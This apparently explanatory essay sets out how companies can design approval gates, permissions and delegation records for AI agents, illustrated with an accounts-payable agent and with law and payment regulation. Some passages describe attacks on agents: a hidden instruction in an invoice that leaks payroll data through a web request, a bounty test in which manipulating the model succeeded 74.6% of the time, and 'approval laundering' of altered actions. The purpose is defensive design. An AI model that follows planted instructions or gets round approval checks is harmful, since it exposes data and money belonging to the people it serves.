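People disagree about how many interruptions are worthwhile. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that Claude Code asked for approval of every file change and command by default, and that some developers turned the checks off. Anthropic then introduced auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer decides instead. On Anthropic's team plan, an administrator has to approve auto mode before anyone can use it.

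A user's preference for fewer checks should count in proportion to how much of the possible harm that user would bear. A developer working on a private project with a backup can reasonably choose fewer checks, because most of the possible loss would be their own. An employee who turns off approval for payments is risking the company's money, and a careless email to an auditor could expose customers who never agreed to the risk.

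An organisation can set minimum checks that nobody can switch off and let users add their own. If the minimum doesn't cover 300-euro payments, a cautious clerk could still ask to see each one while a colleague lets them go through without review. The administrator's control over auto mode gives a company part of this arrangement, because individual developers no longer decide alone whether to relax the checks.

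### Whether AI involvement should trigger approval

An action's origin might also matter if the same action is riskier when an AI system proposes it than when a person does. Bucci and colleagues argue that agents make different kinds of mistakes from people, and make them faster and on a larger scale. Silverlock adds that an agent can copy a table of data and send it outside the company before controls designed for human speed react.

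Repetition is the clearest danger for the accounts agent. Suppose it misreads a new invoice format and sends each 300-euro payment to the wrong account. If it processes 200 invoices in an hour, it would lose 60,000 euros in that time. A clerk who makes the same mistake and processes ten invoices a day would lose 3,000 euros by the evening, and a supplier might complain before the loss grew much larger.

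The danger in this example comes from speed and volume, and an ordinary script with a bug could do the same damage. A daily limit on unapproved payments would limit the loss in both cases. A rule that applied only to AI would not cover the script, and it would also require approval for harmless actions, such as drafting a payment.

AI involvement may still be a useful signal when a company has little experience with an agent. The company can assume the agent makes mistakes often and ask for more approvals until it has a record of how often the agent is wrong.

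Reports about Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 describe both kinds of rule. The Financial Times reported that the company would tighten its controls on AI-assisted work after a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the story, quotes a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI among the factors that contributed to the outages. Under the reported plan, senior engineers would sign off on AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026).

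Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document before the meeting about the outages. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether Amazon adopted the sign-off rule, considered it and dropped it, or never planned it.

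A second reported measure was based on the importance of the system. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change in an approval tool and get two people to review it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says these systems included ordering and payments. Amazon's denial concerned approval requirements for engineers who use AI, so it does not obviously contradict the reports of this measure.

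The two rules would often select different changes for review. Under the reported sign-off rule, a junior engineer who used AI to fix a typo on an internal page would need a senior colleague's approval, but a senior engineer who used it to rewrite the checkout would not. A rule based on the importance of the system would reverse both decisions.

One of the outages also suggests that AI involvement is a poor test of which changes need approval. According to NDTV, Amazon's internal documents attribute a 5 March outage that lost 6.3 million orders to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. A rule covering only AI-assisted changes would have caught it only if AI had been involved. However, these are press accounts of internal documents, and they do not measure whether the reset prevented any outages.

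As agents write more of a company's code, a rule triggered by AI involvement also ends up covering nearly every change, so it no longer helps distinguish between them. Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews code through automated checks, AI reviewers and "risk-based human approval", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

### Older rules that also bind senior people

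Organisations had rules like this long before they had AI agents. A company might let a team leader approve purchases up to 1,000 euros, a department head up to 10,000 and a director anything larger. If the amount requires someone else's signature, rank determines who signs.

Spending limits carry over easily to agents because software can check a payment's amount without evaluating its purpose. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes software that checks every tool call against fixed limits. In one example, an agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day.

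Uchibeke, whose company makes the software, tested it by offering a $5,000 bounty to people who could trick an agent into breaking its rules. Attackers succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that manipulating the model does not defeat a strict check outside it. The test does not show that payments within a limit are correct, and Uchibeke acknowledges that the software cannot prevent unintended effects from actions the policy allows. The software also denies all payments above the limit. The design includes an option to pass the action to a person instead, but the working version does not yet have it.

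Banks add a rule called separation of duties, which prevents one person from completing a risky transaction alone. One employee enters a large transfer and another must release it, even when the first is a department head. Role-based software can enforce this by barring anyone from holding both roles, or by letting people hold both but not use them on the same transfer. The second version suits a small department where staff cover for each other. But if a director has one agent enter a payment and another release it, the director controls both steps and can complete the payment alone.

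Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), described a general version of this rule, called separation of privilege. Where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is better than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Shostack, in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, quotes their reason, which is that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to compromise the information. In the accounts department, the agent can misread an invoice by accident, a forged invoice can deceive it, and an employee can misuse it to steal.

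Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes, which need two keys, and a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* describes such two-person control as a way to stop a subverted individual from acting alone. In the United States, however, the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the two-person rule applies to the people who carry out the order. The rule guards against unauthorised or mistaken execution but does little about a bad decision by the president.

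In another of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, an airline might prevent its reservation staff from printing passenger lists, so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management. The police may well be entitled to the list, but the airline still wants a suitable person to consider the disclosure because of what it would reveal.

All of these rules lose their value if the two approvals are not independent. If an attacker has taken over the director's account, a second approval from that account adds no protection.

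### A decision procedure for the accounts agent

A company can combine the requester's authority with the sensitivity of the action by asking four questions in order:

1. **Is it permitted?** If the rules do not allow this action for this requester and this agent, the software refuses it.
2. **Was this exact action requested?** The software compares the details of the action with those the requester supplied. Routine steps that serve the task, such as opening the invoice, can continue to the next question. If an action falls outside the task, the agent goes back to the requester.
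3. **How sensitive is it?** If its highest sensitivity score is 3, someone has to approve it. Otherwise it goes ahead, within daily limits.
4. **Who may approve it?** The approver needs authority over that kind of action. For payments above 10,000 euros and changes to bank details, the approver must also be someone other than the requester. For other sensitive actions, a requester with the right authority may approve, and an exact request counts as that approval.

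The second question is the hardest to automate. Software can compare two account numbers, but a person or another model has to judge whether an unrequested step serves the task.

The table applies the procedure to the eight accounts actions. In this example, clerks may pay suppliers, update supplier records and write to the auditor, but they have no access to payroll and cannot approve the release of customers' data. The director can do all of these things. Nobody may delete last year's invoices, because the law requires the company to keep them.

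| Action | A clerk asks | The finance director asks | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Low sensitivity |
| Read the payroll file | Refused | Goes ahead | Permission |
| Draft a payment | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Low sensitivity |
| Pay 300 euros to a known supplier | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Low sensitivity |
| Pay 30,000 euros | Waits for the director | Waits for another senior officer | Sensitivity, then who may approve |
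| Change a supplier's bank details | Waits for a second person | Waits for a second person | Sensitivity, then who may approve |
| Email a spreadsheet to an outside auditor | Waits for the director | Goes ahead if the director named the file and the address; otherwise waits for the director | Exact request |
| Permanently delete last year's invoices | Refused | Refused | Permission |

The auditor's email needs the same approval whether the director or the clerk asks for it, so the rule makes no exception for senior people. The director can send it without a further question because naming the file and the address already gives that approval, while the clerk's request still needs it. If the director only writes "send the auditor what she needs", the agent has to choose the file, so it holds the email for approval.

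The procedure can stop fraud that an identity check would miss. In the example of the 30,000-euro payment, suppose the director writes "Pay Hartmann's invoice today", and the agent finds a forged invoice with a new account number. The director is allowed to make the payment, so under a rule that trusted the director's instructions, the agent would pay the forger. The payment also passes the procedure's first question, but the instruction specified the supplier and not the amount or the account, and the amount alone gives the payment a score of 3. The chief executive, acting as the second person, can then see that the account differs from the one on record and have someone call Hartmann on a number the company already had.

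A clerk could also act as the second person, but may hesitate to refuse a payment that their own boss wants. Fraudsters exploit this hesitation when they pose as a chief executive and demand an urgent transfer. If a small company has nobody else available, it can give the clerk a factual check, such as calling the supplier to confirm the account number. The payment then depends on the result of the call, and the clerk does not have to judge whether the director made a good decision.

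## Looking things up for someone and acting in their name

A clerk can ask the accounts agent what the company owes Hartmann, a supplier, or tell it to pay Hartmann. Answering the question is read-only delegation, in which an agent looks things up for someone but cannot change anything. Making the payment is accountable execution, in which the agent takes an action that changes something and an identified person or organisation answers for it.

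The difference suggests letting agents read freely and asking a person before they change anything. Some systems already work roughly this way. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets scientists use AI agents to run computations on shared machines and asks the user to approve operations that change something. This rule is easy to apply, but it misses some of the most harmful things an agent can do. Emailing a spreadsheet to an outside auditor changes none of the company's accounts, yet it had the highest total score of the eight accounts actions.

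Drafting and proposing lie between looking things up and acting. A draft has no effect until a person or program uses it, and in a proposal the agent asks someone to approve or reject an exact action. Whether these steps are harmless depends on what happens to the draft and who receives the proposal. If a bank's software releases every saved payment at five o'clock, saving a draft payment is enough to send the money. Asking a clerk whether to order 200 chairs commits nobody, but sending the same proposal to a furniture supplier may count as a legal offer, which becomes a contract if the supplier accepts it.

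### How programmers separate reading from changing

Programmers distinguished between reading data and changing it long before AI agents existed. *RFC 9110*, the standard for the HTTP protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, gives one definition. Every web request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit a form or DELETE to remove something. Section 9.2.1 calls a method "safe" if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so the browser or other program making the request does not ask for or expect any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. GET is safe, but POST and DELETE are not.

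A safe request can still have side effects. Most servers record each request in a log, which could eventually fill the disk and crash the server, and a click on an advertisement often costs the advertiser money. These requests are still safe under the standard, because the client did not ask for the side effects and "cannot be held accountable" for them.

The website's owner has to keep safe requests safe. If a site has a link ending in "page?do=delete", the owner must make sure that fetching it deletes nothing. Otherwise a search engine's crawler, which fetches every link it finds, could erase the site's content. The standard also recommends that browsers present safe and unsafe actions differently, so that users can know an action is unsafe before requesting it.

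Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, similarly separated looking things up from changing them inside programs. In *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (1988), he argued that each routine should be either a command, which changes something and returns no result, or a query, which returns a result and makes no observable change. A routine that reports the next free invoice number and marks it as used does both. Meyer would split it into a query that reports the number and a command that advances it, so that repeating the query gives the same answer. He allowed queries to make hidden changes, such as storing a result to avoid recalculating it, as long as these did not affect later answers.

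Both definitions depend on programmers following them. A tool called "get invoice" may also write to the database, and the agent can't tell that from the name. A company can enforce read-only delegation more reliably by giving the agent a database login without write permission.

### Does reading need approval?

The case for letting agents read without approval is that reading doesn't change any records, move any money or commit anyone to anything. If an agent opens the wrong invoice, it can then open the right one. An agent may also open dozens of documents to settle one bill, so a clerk who had to approve each one would spend a lot of time preventing almost no loss.

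This is convincing for an ordinary invoice. It is less convincing when reading does harm in some way other than changing the document.

Permission rules should stop the agent from opening the payroll file for a clerk in another team. But if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, opening the file sends employees' salaries to that company, even if the payroll manager asked for them. The accounts department can settle this once, through its contract with the model's provider and its choice of files the agent may open, so a person doesn't need to approve every read.

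Human assistants also read confidential files, but the law limits what they may do with the information. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US law on people who act for others, includes a duty not to use or pass on confidential information for one's own purposes or an outsider's. Software cannot owe this duty, so the company has to restrict what an agent can do with the information it reads.

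**A web request that carries data out.** Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, telling the agent to open a web address that contains the payroll figures. The agent sends an ordinary GET request, and the attacker's server logs the address, salaries included. *RFC 9110* accepts this kind of logging as a side effect of a safe request. It does warn that addresses can expose sensitive data and suggests sending such data in the body of a POST request instead, but the server still receives the data that way.

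*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) proposes a new type of request that sends content to a server for processing without asking the server to change anything. A QUERY request could deliver the entire payroll file to a stranger and still be "safe" in the standard's sense, because the term refers to changes and not to secrecy.

Data can also leak without an attacker. If the payroll manager asks whether an employee's salary is normal for the job, the agent might type the employee's name and salary into a search engine. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how agents should prove their authority, treats web search as a simple task that needs no additional authorisation. That is reasonable for looking up train times, but not for every search by an agent that can read private files.

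Looking something up can change a record. Opening an email can mark it as read, so the person who should have answered it overlooks it. When a lender checks someone's credit report, the check may appear on the report and lower the person's credit score. In both cases the requester wanted only information, but someone familiar with these systems could have foreseen the change.

Facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. Suppose a clerk may see each department's total monthly pay and the list of new employees. The sales team's total rises from 21,400 euros in April to 25,900 in May, and the only change is one new employee. That person therefore earns 4,500 euros a month. The clerk could always have worked this out, but an agent can do it for every department in seconds.

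Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. They recommend tracking who gave authority to whom separately from where information came from and where it can go. The clerk has authority for both reads, so only tracking the information would reveal the problem. A check on the agent's answer can stop the disclosure if the agent works out the salary itself. But if it reports the two totals in separate answers, no single action reveals the salary, so the company needs limits that cover several steps.

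### Three questions instead of read or write

These cases suggest replacing the question "does the agent read or write?" with three others:

1. **Does anything change?** This includes side effects that the company can foresee, even if nobody asked for them.
2. **Does information reach someone new?** Someone new is a person or organisation outside the group that the company has already cleared to see the information.
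3. **Does anyone become bound?** An action binds someone if it creates or settles an obligation, or gives an outsider a statement that they are entitled to rely on.

| Action | Does anything change? | Does information reach someone new? | Does anyone become bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice for an accounts clerk | No | No | No |
| Read the payroll file for a clerk in another team | No | Yes, the clerk | No |
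| Search the web for an employee's name and salary | No | Yes, the search company | No |
| Take the next free invoice number | Yes | No | No |
| Save a draft payment | Yes, but the clerk can delete it | No | No |
| Accept a website's terms to read its price list | No | No | Yes, the company |
| Tell a customer about the refund policy | No | No, the policy is public | Possibly, the company |
| Email a spreadsheet to an outside auditor | No | Yes, the auditor | Possibly, the company |
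| Pay 300 euros to a known supplier | Yes | No | Yes, the payment settles a debt |

If all three answers are no, the action is truly read-only and can go ahead without approval as long as the rules permit it. If any answer is yes, the company still has to consider how much harm the action could do before deciding whether a person must approve it. A draft payment that a clerk can delete, for example, would do very little harm.

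The first question is stricter than the web standard. *RFC 9110* settles whether the client or the website is at fault for a side effect, but a company deciding whether to ask for approval wants to prevent the harm, whoever would be at fault. The company can ignore a routine log entry on its own server, but it should count the agent marking an email as read if a colleague might then miss it.

### What it takes to act for someone

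If someone is to answer for an agent's action, four things have to be in place:

- an identified principal, which is the person or organisation the agent acts for
- authority for this particular action
- a record of what the agent did and who authorised it
- someone who can explain the action and repair any harm

The law of agency deals with the first two when one person acts for another. Lawyers call the person who acts an "agent", which the American Law Institute defines as a person who consents to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook author on agency law, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The rules for human representatives are still a useful comparison.

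A human representative has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to take the action. That belief must be based on something the principal said or did. Suppose a director tells an assistant to "pay the overdue invoices". The assistant has authority to pay an ordinary bill without asking, but would struggle to justify paying 30,000 euros to an account that nobody recognises. The legal test is what a sensible person would have understood the instruction to mean. A company that gives the same instruction to an AI agent cannot count on the agent to interpret it sensibly and should set explicit limits in its permission and approval rules.

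However, a company's internal limits may not protect it from outsiders' claims. A representative has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the representative may act for the principal. Suppose a company has honoured a purchasing manager's orders of up to 50,000 euros for two years, then lowers the manager's limit to 10,000 euros without telling its suppliers. A supplier who accepts a 20,000-euro order may still be able to enforce it. A company that lowers its AI agent's limit without telling suppliers could face a similar claim, so it should use software that blocks orders above the new limit before they reach the supplier.

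### Approval after the event

A principal can also accept an unauthorised action afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the principal is then bound as if the representative had had authority from the start. DeMott adds that the principal must know all the material facts and that the acceptance must refer to a specific action.

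In one US case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. A fund for victims of dishonest lawyers paid the client $25,000. The insurer that had paid the lawyer argued that the client had accepted the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that the client's conduct did not clearly amount to ratification and that the facts needed further investigation. Nothing the client had signed indicated that taking money from the fund meant accepting the settlement.

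By the same standard, a manager who skims a list of 200 agent actions at the end of the day has probably not ratified any of them. But silence can sometimes count as acceptance. Past dealings may give the other side good reason to treat silence as consent, and a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an action may have accepted it. A company that keeps the 200 chairs its agent ordered without authority may therefore have to pay for them.

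Ratification also gives the principal an advantage over the other side. DeMott compares it to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether prices have moved before deciding whether to accept the deal. Meanwhile, the other side may have turned down other buyers. A company that discovers an unauthorised order should therefore tell the supplier promptly whether it accepts.

It is unclear whether ratification applies to software. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which five companies faced claims over an unlawful advertising text that another firm had sent. The court held that the companies could not ratify the text if the sender had not acted as their agent. If a program can never legally be an agent, a court would need another basis for holding its user to the program's actions.

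### Contracts that nobody reviewed

US law treats software as a tool, so people are bound by what their software does. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for states to adopt, took this approach in its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

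The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. The program's actions count as those of the person who uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Maine Legislature, *§9414. Automated transaction*). According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

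A company therefore cannot escape a contract just because nobody approved it. According to the comments, AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. But the Act leaves ordinary contract law in place, so a supplier who knows that an order for 10,000 chairs must be a mistake may still be unable to enforce it.

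Section 10 lets people undo some of their own errors. Suppose someone types 100 chairs instead of 10 into a shop's ordering software. They can cancel the order if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided they notify the shop promptly, return or destroy the chairs as it reasonably asks, and have not used or benefited from them.

This protection does not apply if the accounts agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10, because it covers only errors that individuals make. The company could rely on the general law of mistake, or on a checking procedure agreed with the supplier beforehand, such as confirming every order above 50 chairs. If the company follows the procedure and the supplier skips a confirmation that would have revealed the mistake, the company can cancel. A company whose agents place large orders therefore has a reason to negotiate such a procedure.

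The comments suggest that sellers show buyers a confirmation screen with the full order, which resembles an approval gate run by the seller. An individual who has the chance to check the screen but misses the error loses the special right to cancel. An AI agent that clicks through the screen without checking the order against its instructions doesn't protect its user either.

Reading can matter here in two ways. The comments note that someone who has received information by mistake may be unable to cancel, because returning a file doesn't remove the benefit of having seen it. They also say that clicking "I agree" on a website that allows only personal use of its information is binding on a visitor who then downloads the information and uses it for something else. An agent that accepts such terms to read a price list could therefore limit how the company may use the prices.

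### When an answer creates liability

Giving someone information can make a company liable even if its software does nothing else. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about its reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page explaining that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

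Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

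Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

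The decision carries limited legal weight. In an email to other specialists titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal never considered whether they would have protected it. The central finding is less surprising, since a company would also be responsible for a false statement on an ordinary page of its website.

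The chatbot's answer needed no approval under the read/write distinction, because the chatbot changed nothing. It would not have needed approval under the second question either, since the refund policy was public. Only the third question reveals the risk that a customer may rely on the answer and the company may have to pay.

A person could hardly approve every answer a chatbot gives to customers. A company could instead have someone approve the wording on refunds once, and build the chatbot so that it can only quote that text. This would be a standing approval for a narrow class of answers. Questions the text does not cover could go to an employee.

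The case also shows why someone has to be able to repair a mistake as well as explain it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline later told the tribunal it had offered a $200 coupon. Moffatt did not accept a coupon and still had to bring a claim to recover the difference in fares.

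### Recording who authorised what

A website can't tell an agent from its user if the agent logs in with the user's password. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to an online clinic this way. The clinic's software treats the login as the doctor's and opens every patient record, including a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The agent can process only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without the specialist's comments, and the doctor may rely on that recommendation. If the login had identified the agent and its limitations, the clinic could have asked a person to watch the video.

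South and colleagues propose "authenticated delegation", which lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. Their design extends two standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant one service access to data in another, such as a calendar, without sharing a password. OpenID Connect lets a service confirm who the user is.

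For the accounts agent, the design would work as follows:

1. The director logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who a user is.
2. The director registers the agent with the provider.
3. The director issues a delegation token, a digital statement that authorises the agent to do certain tasks.
4. The agent presents the token to the bank with its payment request.
5. The bank checks the token with the provider and refuses any request outside its limits.

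The full credential can include the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, information about the user, and cryptographic signatures that show whether anyone has altered it. For purchases, South and colleagues recommend that a booking service store the card details and enforce a spending limit, so the user doesn't have to give the model the card number and trust it to stay within budget.

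In *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of agents that work inside their users' accounts, Zhang and Xu (2026) add that users should be able to revoke such authority at any time. The bank or shop also has an interest, because automated requests can overload its systems or make fraud harder to detect. Zhang and Xu therefore favour protecting access for agents that meet agreed standards, while letting platforms refuse the rest.

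Thareja and colleagues' system already links agents to people in a similar way. Each scientist's agent runs under the scientist's identity, and every session starts with a new access token, so the shared machines can trace each job to a person and apply that person's limits. Case studies on weather, gravitational waves and other topics showed the system working as designed, but did not measure how many mistakes its controls prevent.

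A valid token, like the director's login, does not show that the director approved a particular payment. OAuth also lets access continue after the user has gone offline, so a valid token does not show that anyone was watching.

### Why a log does not settle who is responsible

Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice for 30,000 euros, and the log shows the time, the account, the director's token and the chief executive's approval. This establishes who did what, but several people may have contributed to the loss. The director gave a vague instruction, an administrator may have set the approval rules badly, and the chief executive approved an account number that did not match the one on record. If the approval screen did not show the mismatch, it would be unfair to blame the chief executive just because their name is in the log.

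The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* also separates whose act an electronic record was from the record's legal effect. Under Section 9, any reliable evidence can be used to show whose act it was, including evidence from security procedures. The legal effect depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law.

Responsibility is easier to trace when people delegate to other people than to AI agents. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned, testify and face sanctions. An AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has decided who answers for it. The same problem arises when one agent approves another's payment and the log contains only the names of two programs.

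A company can close much of this gap by assigning responsibilities before the agent starts work. The requester could be responsible for the instruction, the head of finance for the limits and approval rules, and the approver for checking the details on the screen. The company would still be accountable to suppliers and customers. It should also name an employee who can suspend the agent, contact the bank and authorise a refund, and a deputy to cover absences.

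## What an approval must cover to be valid

If the log shows that the chief executive approved the 30,000-euro payment to the forger, it proves only that someone clicked yes. For that yes to count as a valid approval, five conditions have to hold:

1. The approver has authority over this kind of action.
2. The approver is not the requester, if the company separates those duties.
3. The approver sees the real details of the action, including everything on which the harm depends.
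4. The software runs the action that the approver saw, and any change cancels the approval.
5. The approver answers, and the software acts, within a time limit.

A company can use its list of roles to check authority and separation of duties. The other conditions depend on how it builds the approval gate.

### Approving the action that will run

The approval screen should take its details from the model's request, not from the agent's description of it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance for companies that run agents, describes a feature that pauses the agent and gives the application the function's name and exact input values for the user to approve or reject. If the model is acting on a forged invoice, the description may read "Pay Hartmann's June invoice", but the input values contain the forger's account number.

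AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences. The reasoning is the least reliable of these, because a fooled model will give plausible reasons for paying. For the 30,000-euro payment, it would be more useful to show the account number next to the one in the supplier's record, with the date that record last changed.

An accurate approval screen doesn't help if the action changes after the approver says yes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. The paper recommends a second check if any detail changes after the review. To detect a change, the software can compute a fingerprint of the action, a short code that changes if any detail does, and store it with the approval.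 Just before running the action, it computes the fingerprint again and checks that the two match.

The fingerprint has to cover both the details and what they refer to. Suppose a clerk approves emailing "report.csv" to the auditor, and the agent then rewrites the file. The file name and the address still match, but the auditor receives different data. The software can prevent this by including the file's contents in the fingerprint.

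An approval should also work only once. Otherwise the agent could repeat an approved 300-euro payment, and every detail would match.

### When nobody answers

An approval gate needs one deadline for answering the request and another for acting on the approval. If the director approves a payment on Monday but the agent makes it on Friday, the supplier may have reported a hacked email account in between. A sample policy from Microsoft requires two approvers and gives them 30 minutes to answer.

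AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if the reviewer has no deadline to answer. If the deadline passes without an answer, AWS suggests asking a second reviewer, escalating to management, or defaulting to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action.

Blocking is the usual default for sensitive actions because a wrong action tends to do more harm than a late one. Suppose again that the agent gets 0.5% of its payments wrong and that stopping a good payment costs the company 40 euros in late fees and extra work. If nobody answers the approval request for a 30,000-euro payment, letting the payment go ahead costs 150 euros on average, while blocking it costs about 40.

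If errors are no more common when the approver is away, going ahead with a 3,000-euro payment costs only 15 euros on average, so blocking looks like the worse choice. But a fraudster who knows that silence counts as yes can send a forged invoice on a Friday evening, when the approver is likely to be away.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise for medium-risk actions. The user gets a notification and a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds, and the action goes ahead if they do nothing. High-risk actions still require explicit approval. The cancellation window protects only users who see the notification in time, so a company shouldn't record silence as approval.

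Blocking an agent's action is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. If the agent notices money leaving for an unknown account and asks to freeze all outgoing payments, refusing by default would let any theft continue. The default should be whichever outcome does less lasting harm. Here, the default should be to allow the freeze, because a clerk can lift it an hour later if it was unnecessary.

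### How European law ties consent to a payment

European payment law already applies several of these conditions to online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code that the bank or other payment provider may accept only once.

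Article 5 ties the code to the payment, a requirement the regulation calls dynamic linking. The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering. The European Commission says it requires the link because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

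If a clerk authenticates a payment of 300 euros to Hartmann and a malicious program then changes the payee, the code no longer works. However, linking the code to the amount and payee can't protect a payer who accepted a false detail from the start. If the director authenticates a payment of 30,000 euros to the account on a forged invoice, the code works, because the director agreed to that amount and payee.

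Under article 16, providers may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if the payer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five.

Both limits count only earlier payments, so each allows slightly more than its stated maximum. If each payment is 25 euros, the 100-euro limit allows five payments without authentication, 125 euros in all. The five-payment limit allows six.

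The count resets only when the payer authenticates. A daily limit on an agent's unapproved payments is weaker in this respect, because it resets at midnight even if nobody has reviewed the day's payments. An agent that wrongly pays 90 euros a day under a 100-euro daily limit could do so for months. A 100-euro limit that reset only when a person reviewed the payments would stop it on the second day.

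Article 18 exempts some larger payments if the provider's monitoring rates them as low-risk and its fraud rate stays below a set level. A company could similarly require fewer approvals for its agent only while the agent's measured error rate stays low. Article 17 allows separate arrangements for companies that pay through dedicated systems, if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. A payment that an accounts department sends through its connection to its bank may therefore follow different rules from a consumer's online purchase.

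### The rules that will replace them

The Commission amended the regulation in 2022 and 2023, but articles 5 and 16 still have their original wording. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still has to vote on the text. According to PwC (2026), the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

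The negotiated text in *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (Council of the European Union, 2026) still links approval of a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. It lets the European Banking Authority design the exemptions, so the limits of 30 and 100 euros may change. The exemptions may depend on fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer.

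The text also requires providers to check payments for signs of fraud before carrying them out. If the payer's provider can't show that this happened, it must refund the payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. A company could put the same burden of proof on itself by treating an action as unapproved unless it has a record of what the approver saw.

The new rules do not require authentication for payments that a merchant starts without the payer's involvement, such as a monthly subscription charge. Berryman argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that this exemption does not cover an AI agent's purchases. A customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. The exemption also requires an agreement with the merchant, and the customer has typically instructed only the agent. A standing mandate to the merchant could still qualify, but setting it up online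 with the payment provider involved would require authentication. This is one practitioner's reading of rules that are not yet law.

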